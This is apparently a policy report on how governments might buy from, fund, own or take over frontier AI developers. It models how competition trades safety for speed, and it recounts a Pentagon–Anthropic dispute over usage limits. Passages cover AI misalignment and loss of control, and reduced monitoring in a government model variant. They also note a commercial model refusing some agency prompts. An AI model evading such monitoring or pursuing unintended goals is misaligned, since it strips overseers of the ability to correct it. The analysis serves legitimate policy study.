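# Degrees of State Involvement in AI Developers, from Customer to Owner

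## What a government can be to an AI company

A government can buy from a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI), subsidize the company, guarantee its debts, own shares in it, give it security orders, direct its research or take it over. It can also do several of these at once. Each choice affects how fast the company develops AI and how much risk it accepts. The most serious of these risks is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it.

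This report covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Google DeepMind, and xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The historian Niall Ferguson estimates that around five companies worldwide are in the AI race, perhaps only two and at most a dozen (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). China's leading labs are also private or nearly so, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

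Private investors own the American developers. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI remains private, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its listing in 2027. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

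AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power and commit to paying for it years ahead. Anthropic has promised Google at least about $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Ferguson expects the industry's capital spending to reach up to $9 trillion over five years, and he lists the capacity of capital markets to finance it among the few real limits on the race.

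Sums like these make public money attractive, but not every developer is short of cash. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, and its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Much of what such a company wants from the state is hard to buy. The Cairo Review lists chips, power, permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets.

Governments have their own reasons to become more involved with AI developers, most plainly military ones. Anthropic judged its Mythos model so good at finding software flaws that it withheld the model from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. In early June 2026, press reports described the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The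 Cairo Review argues that a developer that withholds a model on such grounds "has already conceded the central premise behind state control". That seems right about control over release, but it gives the state no reason to own anything.

### Seven arrangements

Most of what governments do to AI developers, or consider doing, falls under seven headings.

- Procurement is government purchase of AI models or services under contract. The Pentagon became a customer of Anthropic this way, and the two later fell out over which military uses the company would allow.
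- A subsidy is public money, tax relief or cheap public resources that lower a developer's costs. A state might, for example, rent out computing power from public data centers below the market price.
- A loan guarantee is a government's promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Congress authorized one for the carmaker Chrysler in 1979.
- An equity stake is a state's holding of shares, with or without votes. The US government has one in the chipmaker Intel.
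- A security mandate is an order or condition, which the government justifies by national security, on who may use a model, how its developer protects it or when it comes out. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards.
- Directed research is work whose goals and deadlines the state sets, whoever carries it out. In the Manhattan Project the US Army set the goal of an atomic bomb, and private contractors built and ran much of the plant.
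- Nationalization is the transfer of ownership or full operating control of a company to the state. In 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with private shareholders.

In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, had also expressed interest in public stakes, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity. How much closer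 such stakes would bring the government to running an AI company depends on which decisions the shares entitle it to make, and they may not entitle it to make any.

### Ownership and control

The seven arrangements, which include a contract and a takeover, cannot be ranked simply from light to heavy by what the state can decide under each. Owning a company is different from controlling it, and Anthropic's shares show how widely the two can differ.

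At the listing Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg notes that none of those shares carries a vote. Meanwhile a single share of another class, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide and no claim on profits at all. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a third class, also of one share, with which a trust elects a majority of the board. (The trust's power has limits: Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.)

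A government in Amazon's position would have $161 billion at stake but no vote, while one in the founders' position would win most shareholder votes without earning any money. A small state shareholding with special rights, such as a veto or a board seat, is usually called a golden share. A golden share of 0.1 percent can give a government more control than an ordinary stake of 20 percent.

A state can also have power over a company in which it owns nothing, as it did when officials restricted Fable 5. Public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, alerted US officials to the possible misuse of the model. If so, Amazon affected the model's release because of its place in the supply chain, and nobody has reported that its shareholding played any part. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may become something like regulators, and that nobody has settled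 who makes the final decision on a release. In the Fable 5 case, companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised.

Four powers lie behind the seven names, and an arrangement can grant any of them without the rest.

A state can be liable for a company's losses without having a claim on its profits. An ordinary shareholder shares in both, but under a loan guarantee, taxpayers pay if the company fails and gain nothing if it succeeds, unless the terms include a fee or some shares.

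Control of use is a say over who may use a model and for what. Control of pace is a say over when training starts, how long testing lasts and when a model comes out. It includes release authority, the power to decide whether and when a model becomes available. A government can have extensive control over use and none over pace. For example, a defense ministry may write detailed terms for its own copy of a model while the developer alone decides when to train the next one. Officials who can hold back a release can slow a company down, but that power doesn't let them make it finish sooner. A state that directs research can slow the work or speed it up, because it sets the deadline.

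Of the four, control of pace most directly affects the choice between speed and caution. Money affects it indirectly, because a treasury that would lose billions if a developer failed has a reason to dislike delay, even if it has no formal say over the developer's pace.

### Control by degrees

A government can acquire powers over an AI company one at a time, because it can hold each without the others. In 2024, two AI governance researchers, Cheng and Katzke, named this process "soft nationalization". They were arguing against a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the US government would soon gather all frontier AI work into a single project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to gain control through many separate measures, in response to events, and to leave the companies' owners in place.

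Cheng and Katzke argue that the US government will treat a takeover of AI companies as a last resort. Private American companies lead the field, and the government will want more control over them as their models improve, because advanced AI will affect the balance of military power and the government treats technological superiority as a top priority. But a full takeover would remove the competition that helped produce the American lead. The government would also have to separate AI labs from corporations worth more than $1 trillion each, against the resistance of their shareholders and lawyers. Cheng and Katzke conclude that it will try lesser measures first, since these can probably meet its security needs.

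They sort the measures into thirteen groups, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, starts with monitoring and ends with government liaisons who work permanently inside a lab. Shareholding starts with a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 percent, moves through golden shares and a voting majority, and ends with a complete buyout. In the most extreme of their three illustrative scenarios, set in 2035, a biotechnology startup finds an AI technique that makes it easy to design viruses that target chosen ethnic groups. The government buys the company outright and bans private research on the technique.

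The concept's list of measures includes one-off contracts and reporting rules, yet most industries sell to the government and report to it, and nobody calls them nationalized. One reader made this objection when the proposal appeared, and the reply conceded that the label fits many of the individual measures badly. The term is more useful for describing how government control grows as many separate powers accumulate, without a change of owner.

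The Cairo Review divides the process into three successive stages. In the first, visibility, the state learns what developers are doing through reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, the state gets a say over certain releases, who may use dangerous capabilities, and whether a company may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The third, operational integration, involves classified development, dependence on defense contracts, secure facilities, and government direction of where computing capacity goes. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if all three fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

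The three stages are a helpful description of what governments might want, but they fit the American record poorly as a sequence, because by mid-2026 the United States had parts of all three and had completed none. Visibility was still voluntary. An executive order of June 2 asked developers to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, had a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson notes is less than a senior researcher at a top lab earns. Yet the government had already restricted Fable 5, a form of conditional permission. The Cairo Review itself reports that Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA, which looks like an early form of operational integration.

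The three stages also leave out money. A government could go through all three without buying a share or guaranteeing a loan, and it could own a tenth of every AI company in the country without entering the first stage.

### Two kinds of race

Much of the worry about state involvement concerns competition. In a commercial race, companies set the pace and aim to beat other companies for customers, investors and talent. In an interstate race, governments set the pace and aim to beat another state. The change from the first to the second, which may be called conversion, alters both who sets the pace and who the rival is.

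Ferguson writes of two AI races already under way, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. The race with China is certainly a real motive. When Trump postponed an earlier version of the executive order in May 2026, he explained that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. But he left the companies to set their own pace. A government that responds to a rival by standing aside gives the companies another reason, or excuse, to race each other quickly, but it does not turn their commercial race into a national one.

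The difference matters for loss of control because it affects whether developers can wait while safety problems are fixed. The underlying danger is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, which threatens people on every side, whoever trains the system. Finding and correcting it takes time, and companies in a commercial race find it hard to wait. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company makes clear that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The filing also describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A government can remove this obstacle, at least among the companies in its own territory, by ordering all of them to wait.

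In a race between states, no authority stands above the competitors to order a delay. A government that might otherwise have ordered one now fears the consequences. It also has reasons for secrecy, and secrecy means fewer people can notice that a model is misaligned. The Cairo Review already doubts that the US government should keep model evaluations classified.

The opposing argument is that two governments could reach an agreement more easily than a dozen companies, because there are fewer of them, they do not need next quarter's revenue, and they can sign treaties. Ferguson draws on the history of nuclear arms control to argue for a détente over AI, and he expects that calmer relations between the superpowers would also make the companies behave better. But the benefit depends on an agreement, and in June 2026 he saw little sign of one. A national government can order its own companies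 to wait without a rival's consent, although the US government had by then decided against binding regulation of AI.

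## How competition sets the trade between risk and speed

When a developer holds back a model to make it safer, it alone loses time and perhaps its lead, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Competitors therefore accept more risk than they would if they decided together. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a petition in July 2026 acknowledged that no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, AI executives were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

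Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how large this effect is and what it depends on. A government can change some of these factors.

### Enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

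Winning is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster for no benefit. The expected gain, seε/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en.

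With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses half the maximum safety level, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. If both had taken every precaution, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster. The probability of disaster rises to 80 percent with five teams and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

Enmity can also exceed 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues mention but set aside. A team that hostile would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. This seems more plausible for governments than for companies, whose shareholders lose money if a competitor wins but still want to survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Conversion may therefore make the race more dangerous even if it reduces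 the number of competitors, because the few that remain fear each other more.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Money can also lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by the winner to give a share of its profits to good causes. A pledge of half the profits halves the effective enmity if the losers value those causes as much as they would value winning, and lowers it by less if they value the causes less. By the same calculation, a 5 percent pledge, the size of the stake that Altman reportedly proposed for US sovereign funds, would remove at most 5 percent of the enmity.

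### The racing hurdle

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot wait, but Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that lets developers wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows several developers from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Gan fixes the safety share and lets each developer choose how much computing power to devote to stronger models, which determines how soon it finishes.

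In every month of this period there is some chance of catastrophe, the hazard. Gan has misalignment in mind, which becomes both likelier and harder to contain as models grow more capable. A slower developer learns more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, which lowers the hazard. It also spends longer at each level, which adds exposure. In Gan's baseline, when developers race, one more month of delay cuts the total hazard by 10.8 percent through added knowledge and puts back 2.6 percent through added exposure. The net saving, a little over 8 percent, is what Gan calls the value of a month, V. (These percentages refer to the sum of the monthly hazards, which is not quite a probability. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, and the probability of catastrophe in that year is about 11 percent.)

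Each extra month of delay reduces risk by less than the month before. A developer therefore delays until another month would reduce risk too little to justify the wait. Its racing hurdle is the smallest reduction in risk for which it would wait another month.

Take one of N equally advanced developers and offer it one more month of delay.

1. The delay lowers the industry's hazard by V/N, since the developer runs only one of N projects. A catastrophe anywhere would destroy its business, so it values this reduction.
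2. It receives its eventual profits a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
3. It becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. The prize makes up a share π of everything the developers stand to gain, and the rest comes to them whoever finishes first. How much a lead matters depends on κ, the contest sensitivity: each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^κ (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity). From a level start, a month's delay costs the developer κ(N−1)π/N.

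It accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

Gan's baseline has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a contest sensitivity of 0.075 and a prize share of one half. With these values, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25 percent a month.

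Now suppose a common rule makes all three wait together. One of them will win the prize whatever the date, so nobody's odds get worse. As a group, they also count the whole hazard, instead of each counting a third of it. The only remaining drawback of waiting is that a later prize is discounted. They therefore accept any month of delay that cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of the cut each required when racing.

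Of the 8.25 percent, impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and the hazard each developer imposes on the others accounts for 0.5. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

### What the calibration can bear

In the baseline, three racing developers put half of their computing power into stronger models and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put 0.06 percent into stronger models and finish in 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

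These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing developers would spend exactly half their computing power on research. The speed and danger of the race are therefore assumptions, and only the comparison with the common rule is a result. The common rule isn't an ideal policy either, because it maximizes what the developers expect to earn and ignores both their customers' benefits and everyone else's losses. No government is likely to order a near-total halt to research for years. If the rule can delay completion by at most a year, the period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

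These results depend on how dangerous AI is to begin with. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the common rule's, and the rule lowers the probability to 4 percent. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the neglect of other people's hazard are enough to make developers race at least as fast as Gan assumed, even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. The survey questions weren't about a full-speed race in particular, so the figures are not directly comparable, but someone who trusts them has less reason to blame the contest for the racing.

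Even at 75 percent, it is hard to separate how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest and how much comes from developers not counting all the hazard from their own research, because each makes the other worse. If Gan removes the contest first, 91 percent of the gap disappears. If Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard from its own research, and then removes the contest, the contest accounts for 39 percent.

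The result on unilateral restraint matters more in practice. If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's pace alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. A company in this situation could sincerely want to slow down and still refuse to go first, which is roughly the position Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's filing.

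### More competitors

In Gan's model, adding a fourth developer raises the hurdle from 8.3 to 10.6 percent and pushes research to its upper limit of 95 percent of computing power. But each new developer brings its own computers, so the industry also grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's resources fixed and divides them among more firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm then moves resources from safety to speed, and the risk of doom rises.

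They also found that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they expect to lose from it but still race. Dziuda told her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This would explain why executives who warn of disaster still spend billions on the technology. It would also explain why they ask to be regulated, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep up.

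The critical size also matters for public funding. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, the extra resources can still reduce the risk, because each firm can afford to spend on safety as well as speed, but when there are many, they increase it. A government that subsidizes AI developers without considering how many there are could therefore raise the risk it wants to reduce.

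Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to the pattern that more competitors raise the danger. It arises when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak, so extra teams make the outcome safer if capability matters enough. Researchers also disagree about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect the rivals to slow down too if the firm's commitment to slowing down is credible. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize, and at the baseline a small slowdown by one firm leaves its rivals' pace unchanged.

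### Whether danger deters

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race would continue however dangerous it became, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out when each player decides when to deploy. The argument works best where a player faces the same catastrophe whether it moves first or lets a rival do so, and is weaker where a developer's own delay makes the world somewhat safer, as in Gan's model.

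Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed or pause at any moment and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety knowledge without government involvement. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Both firms would then be better off going slowly, but neither can make that happen while the other is determined to race.

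Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new models before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the others respond. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information makes things worse. In their example with two teams, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if everyone's capability is public. The results differ because Armstrong's teams move only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond to cheating. Real developers release one model after another and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis seems more realistic, and it gives governments a reason to make developers disclose what they have.

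It is less clear that danger would restrain states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but states hide more than companies do, which makes restraint harder in their model. A RAND model in which competing countries also weigh a first-mover advantage against risks such as uncontrolled AI suggests that incentives will continue to favor acceleration.

### People in a race

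All these models assume competitors who calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put real people in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online and told them that each represented a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

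The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

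The 338 participants in the analysis chose Unsafe anyway, in 64 percent of decisions in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the others. The results did not support either prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han had made before collecting the data: that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general taste for risk would matter.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis, the rival's last move mattered most. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed. It applies when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is narrowly statistically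 significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.11).

The setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe at the center of Gan's model. Strangers playing for a few pounds also don't represent a board of directors or a defense ministry well. Still, most choices were unsafe even when the players themselves stood to lose, and players copied their rivals. Making each competitor bear the consequences of its own risks may therefore not be enough to slow a race.

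### What a state can change

Gan's formula can be used to compare what governments do, although Gan applies it to few of the arrangements covered here. The entries below are inferences from the formula.

| Arrangement | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Procurement | Raises the prize share π if the leading developer gets most of the contracts; lowers it if several developers get similar ones |
| Subsidy | Raises N, the number of developers, if it keeps weak ones in the race; changes the value of a month if it pays for safety research |
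| Loan guarantee | Lowers π if it protects developers that lose; lowers r a little through cheaper credit; may keep N high |
| Equity stake | Makes owners count more of the hazard if the state has votes in several developers; changes little if it has none |
| Security mandate | Replaces the hurdle with a common rule if it sets the pace for everyone; lowers κ if it makes an early finish less valuable |
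| Directed research | Raises N if a public project competes with private ones; lets the state set the pace of the work it directs |
| Nationalization | Lowers N, to one within the country if the state takes over every developer |

The prize share matters most. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the hurdle drops to 4.5 percent a month and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If it rises to 0.75, the hurdle rises to 12 percent and the probability to 81 percent. Cheaper credit does very little. Cutting the discount rate from 0.25 to 0.2 percent a month lowers the hurdle by only 0.15 points. But Gan's developers never run out of money. A developer that had to raise new funds within months might behave as though its discount rate were 2 percent a month, and if all three were in that position, impatience alone would bring the hurdle to 6 percent. A loan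 guarantee might make such companies substantially more patient.

Public money for safety research can lead developers to move faster, which offsets part of the safety gain. In Gan's model, if each month of safety research yields a quarter more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old speed. But the developers speed up, and it falls only to 66 percent. Safety rules that don't address speed have the same drawback. For example, the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not change the racing hurdle.

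If every developer instead published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model the hurdle would fall all the way to that of the common rule. A security mandate that forbids publication prevents this, but it may also keep the findings from a foreign rival, which Gan's model leaves out.

A government has one clear advantage over a company in making these choices, which is that a catastrophe would harm its citizens and not just its investments. It should therefore be willing to wait for safety gains that a developer would pass up. But a government racing another state faces the same kind of competitive pressure that a developer did. It could gain military and political power by winning, and, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) notes, it has an unrestrained rival to fear.

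### Five questions

The following sections compare the seven arrangements using the same five questions. These questions are this report's own, not an established test.

1. Who decides the pace and the release date? Whoever does has a hurdle, and a state's may be higher or lower than a company's.
2. Who bears the losses? This covers both the money lost if a developer fails and the harm done if its AI does, because people who are shielded from a loss have less reason to avoid it.
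3. Who can order a stop? One developer that stops by itself achieves little, so the order has to reach its competitors.
4. Is the rival to be beaten a company or a state? The answer affects the size of the prize, the level of enmity and whether any authority stands above the competitors.
5. Would a rival government answer with a program of its own? If so, a measure that removes a competitor at home may add one abroad.

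A commercial race has been converted if and only if the answer to the first question is "the state" and the answer to the fourth is "another state". The restriction of Fable 5 was not a conversion, because its aim was to prevent misuse and not to get ahead of China. Trump's postponement of his executive order was not a conversion either, because it left the pace to the companies.

The fifth question is included because governments react to what they think a rival is doing. Suppose a government takes control of its developers purely to slow them down. If officials abroad believe it is organizing them to win a race, they may start a program in response. The first government would then be competing with another state, and it would already control how fast its own developers work.

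## The state as customer

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The agencies own no shares in the company and appoint none of its directors, so their influence depends on what they buy and on what terms. In 2026, a disagreement over two of those terms led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security.

### What a contract controls

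A developer usually sells access to a model under a usage policy, which lists what the customer agrees not to do with the model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

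Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. Once a Claude model is running on the military's systems, the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. In practice, a buyer with classified networks therefore has almost complete control over how it uses a model after delivery. The developer can rely only on its contract, and may never learn of a breach.

The state can grant or withhold access to those networks. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the Top Secret clearance it needed for classified projects. A developer without clearance cannot do this work, and one that has clearance can lose it.

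Governments can also ask for their own versions of models. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while the monitor in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Agencies want special versions because the commercial model can refuse their requests, as it did with some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

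### What the government's money is worth

A customer can threaten to leave, but the strength of that threat depends on how much of the seller's income comes from that customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. If paid in full, it would average $50 million every six months, or 0.3 percent of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling in 2025. The share is smaller for Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

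The agreements understate what the government spends, because agencies also get Claude through other companies, such as the defense software firm Palantir. The Pentagon's request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026 overstates it by far more, because that is a budget line and not income to these companies.

A government can do much more damage if it drives away other customers. Anthropic told the court that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company about the government's actions, many of them unsure whether they could safely keep using Claude. A loss of $3 billion would have been many times what the Pentagon was paying, though Anthropic could probably have survived it, since it was under a tenth of a year's revenue at the pace of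 the first half.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth's statement comes from a paragraph about how quickly the military adopts AI, which goes on to order measurements of "deployment velocity". He did not tell developers there when to train a model, though the statement alone looks like an instruction to build AI before anyone knows how to control it. He did not define alignment, but he ranked speed above it for systems that the military might use in war, and he gave no threshold at which the ranking would reverse.

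Two other parts of the strategy make the sentence matter in practice. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion". He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He said "we are blowing up these barriers" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

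Before the military approves a new Claude model, the Pentagon and cloud providers test it themselves, without Anthropic's supervision. The buyer's testing matters more than usual here because Anthropic cannot see classified use. If the Pentagon rushes the evaluations, Anthropic cannot compensate later by monitoring the model's behavior.

The strategy also required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include, within 180 days, language permitting "any lawful use", a demand that set off the dispute.

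### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating in the fall of 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its three million staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

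Their trust suffered after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael later wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

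Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

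Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws. Michael apparently still hoped for a deal. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract language: "I think we are very close here". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

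### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's relationship with it collapsed. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". OpenAI and xAI have presumably accepted "any lawful use" language regardless, because the January strategy required it in all the Pentagon's AI contracts by early July.

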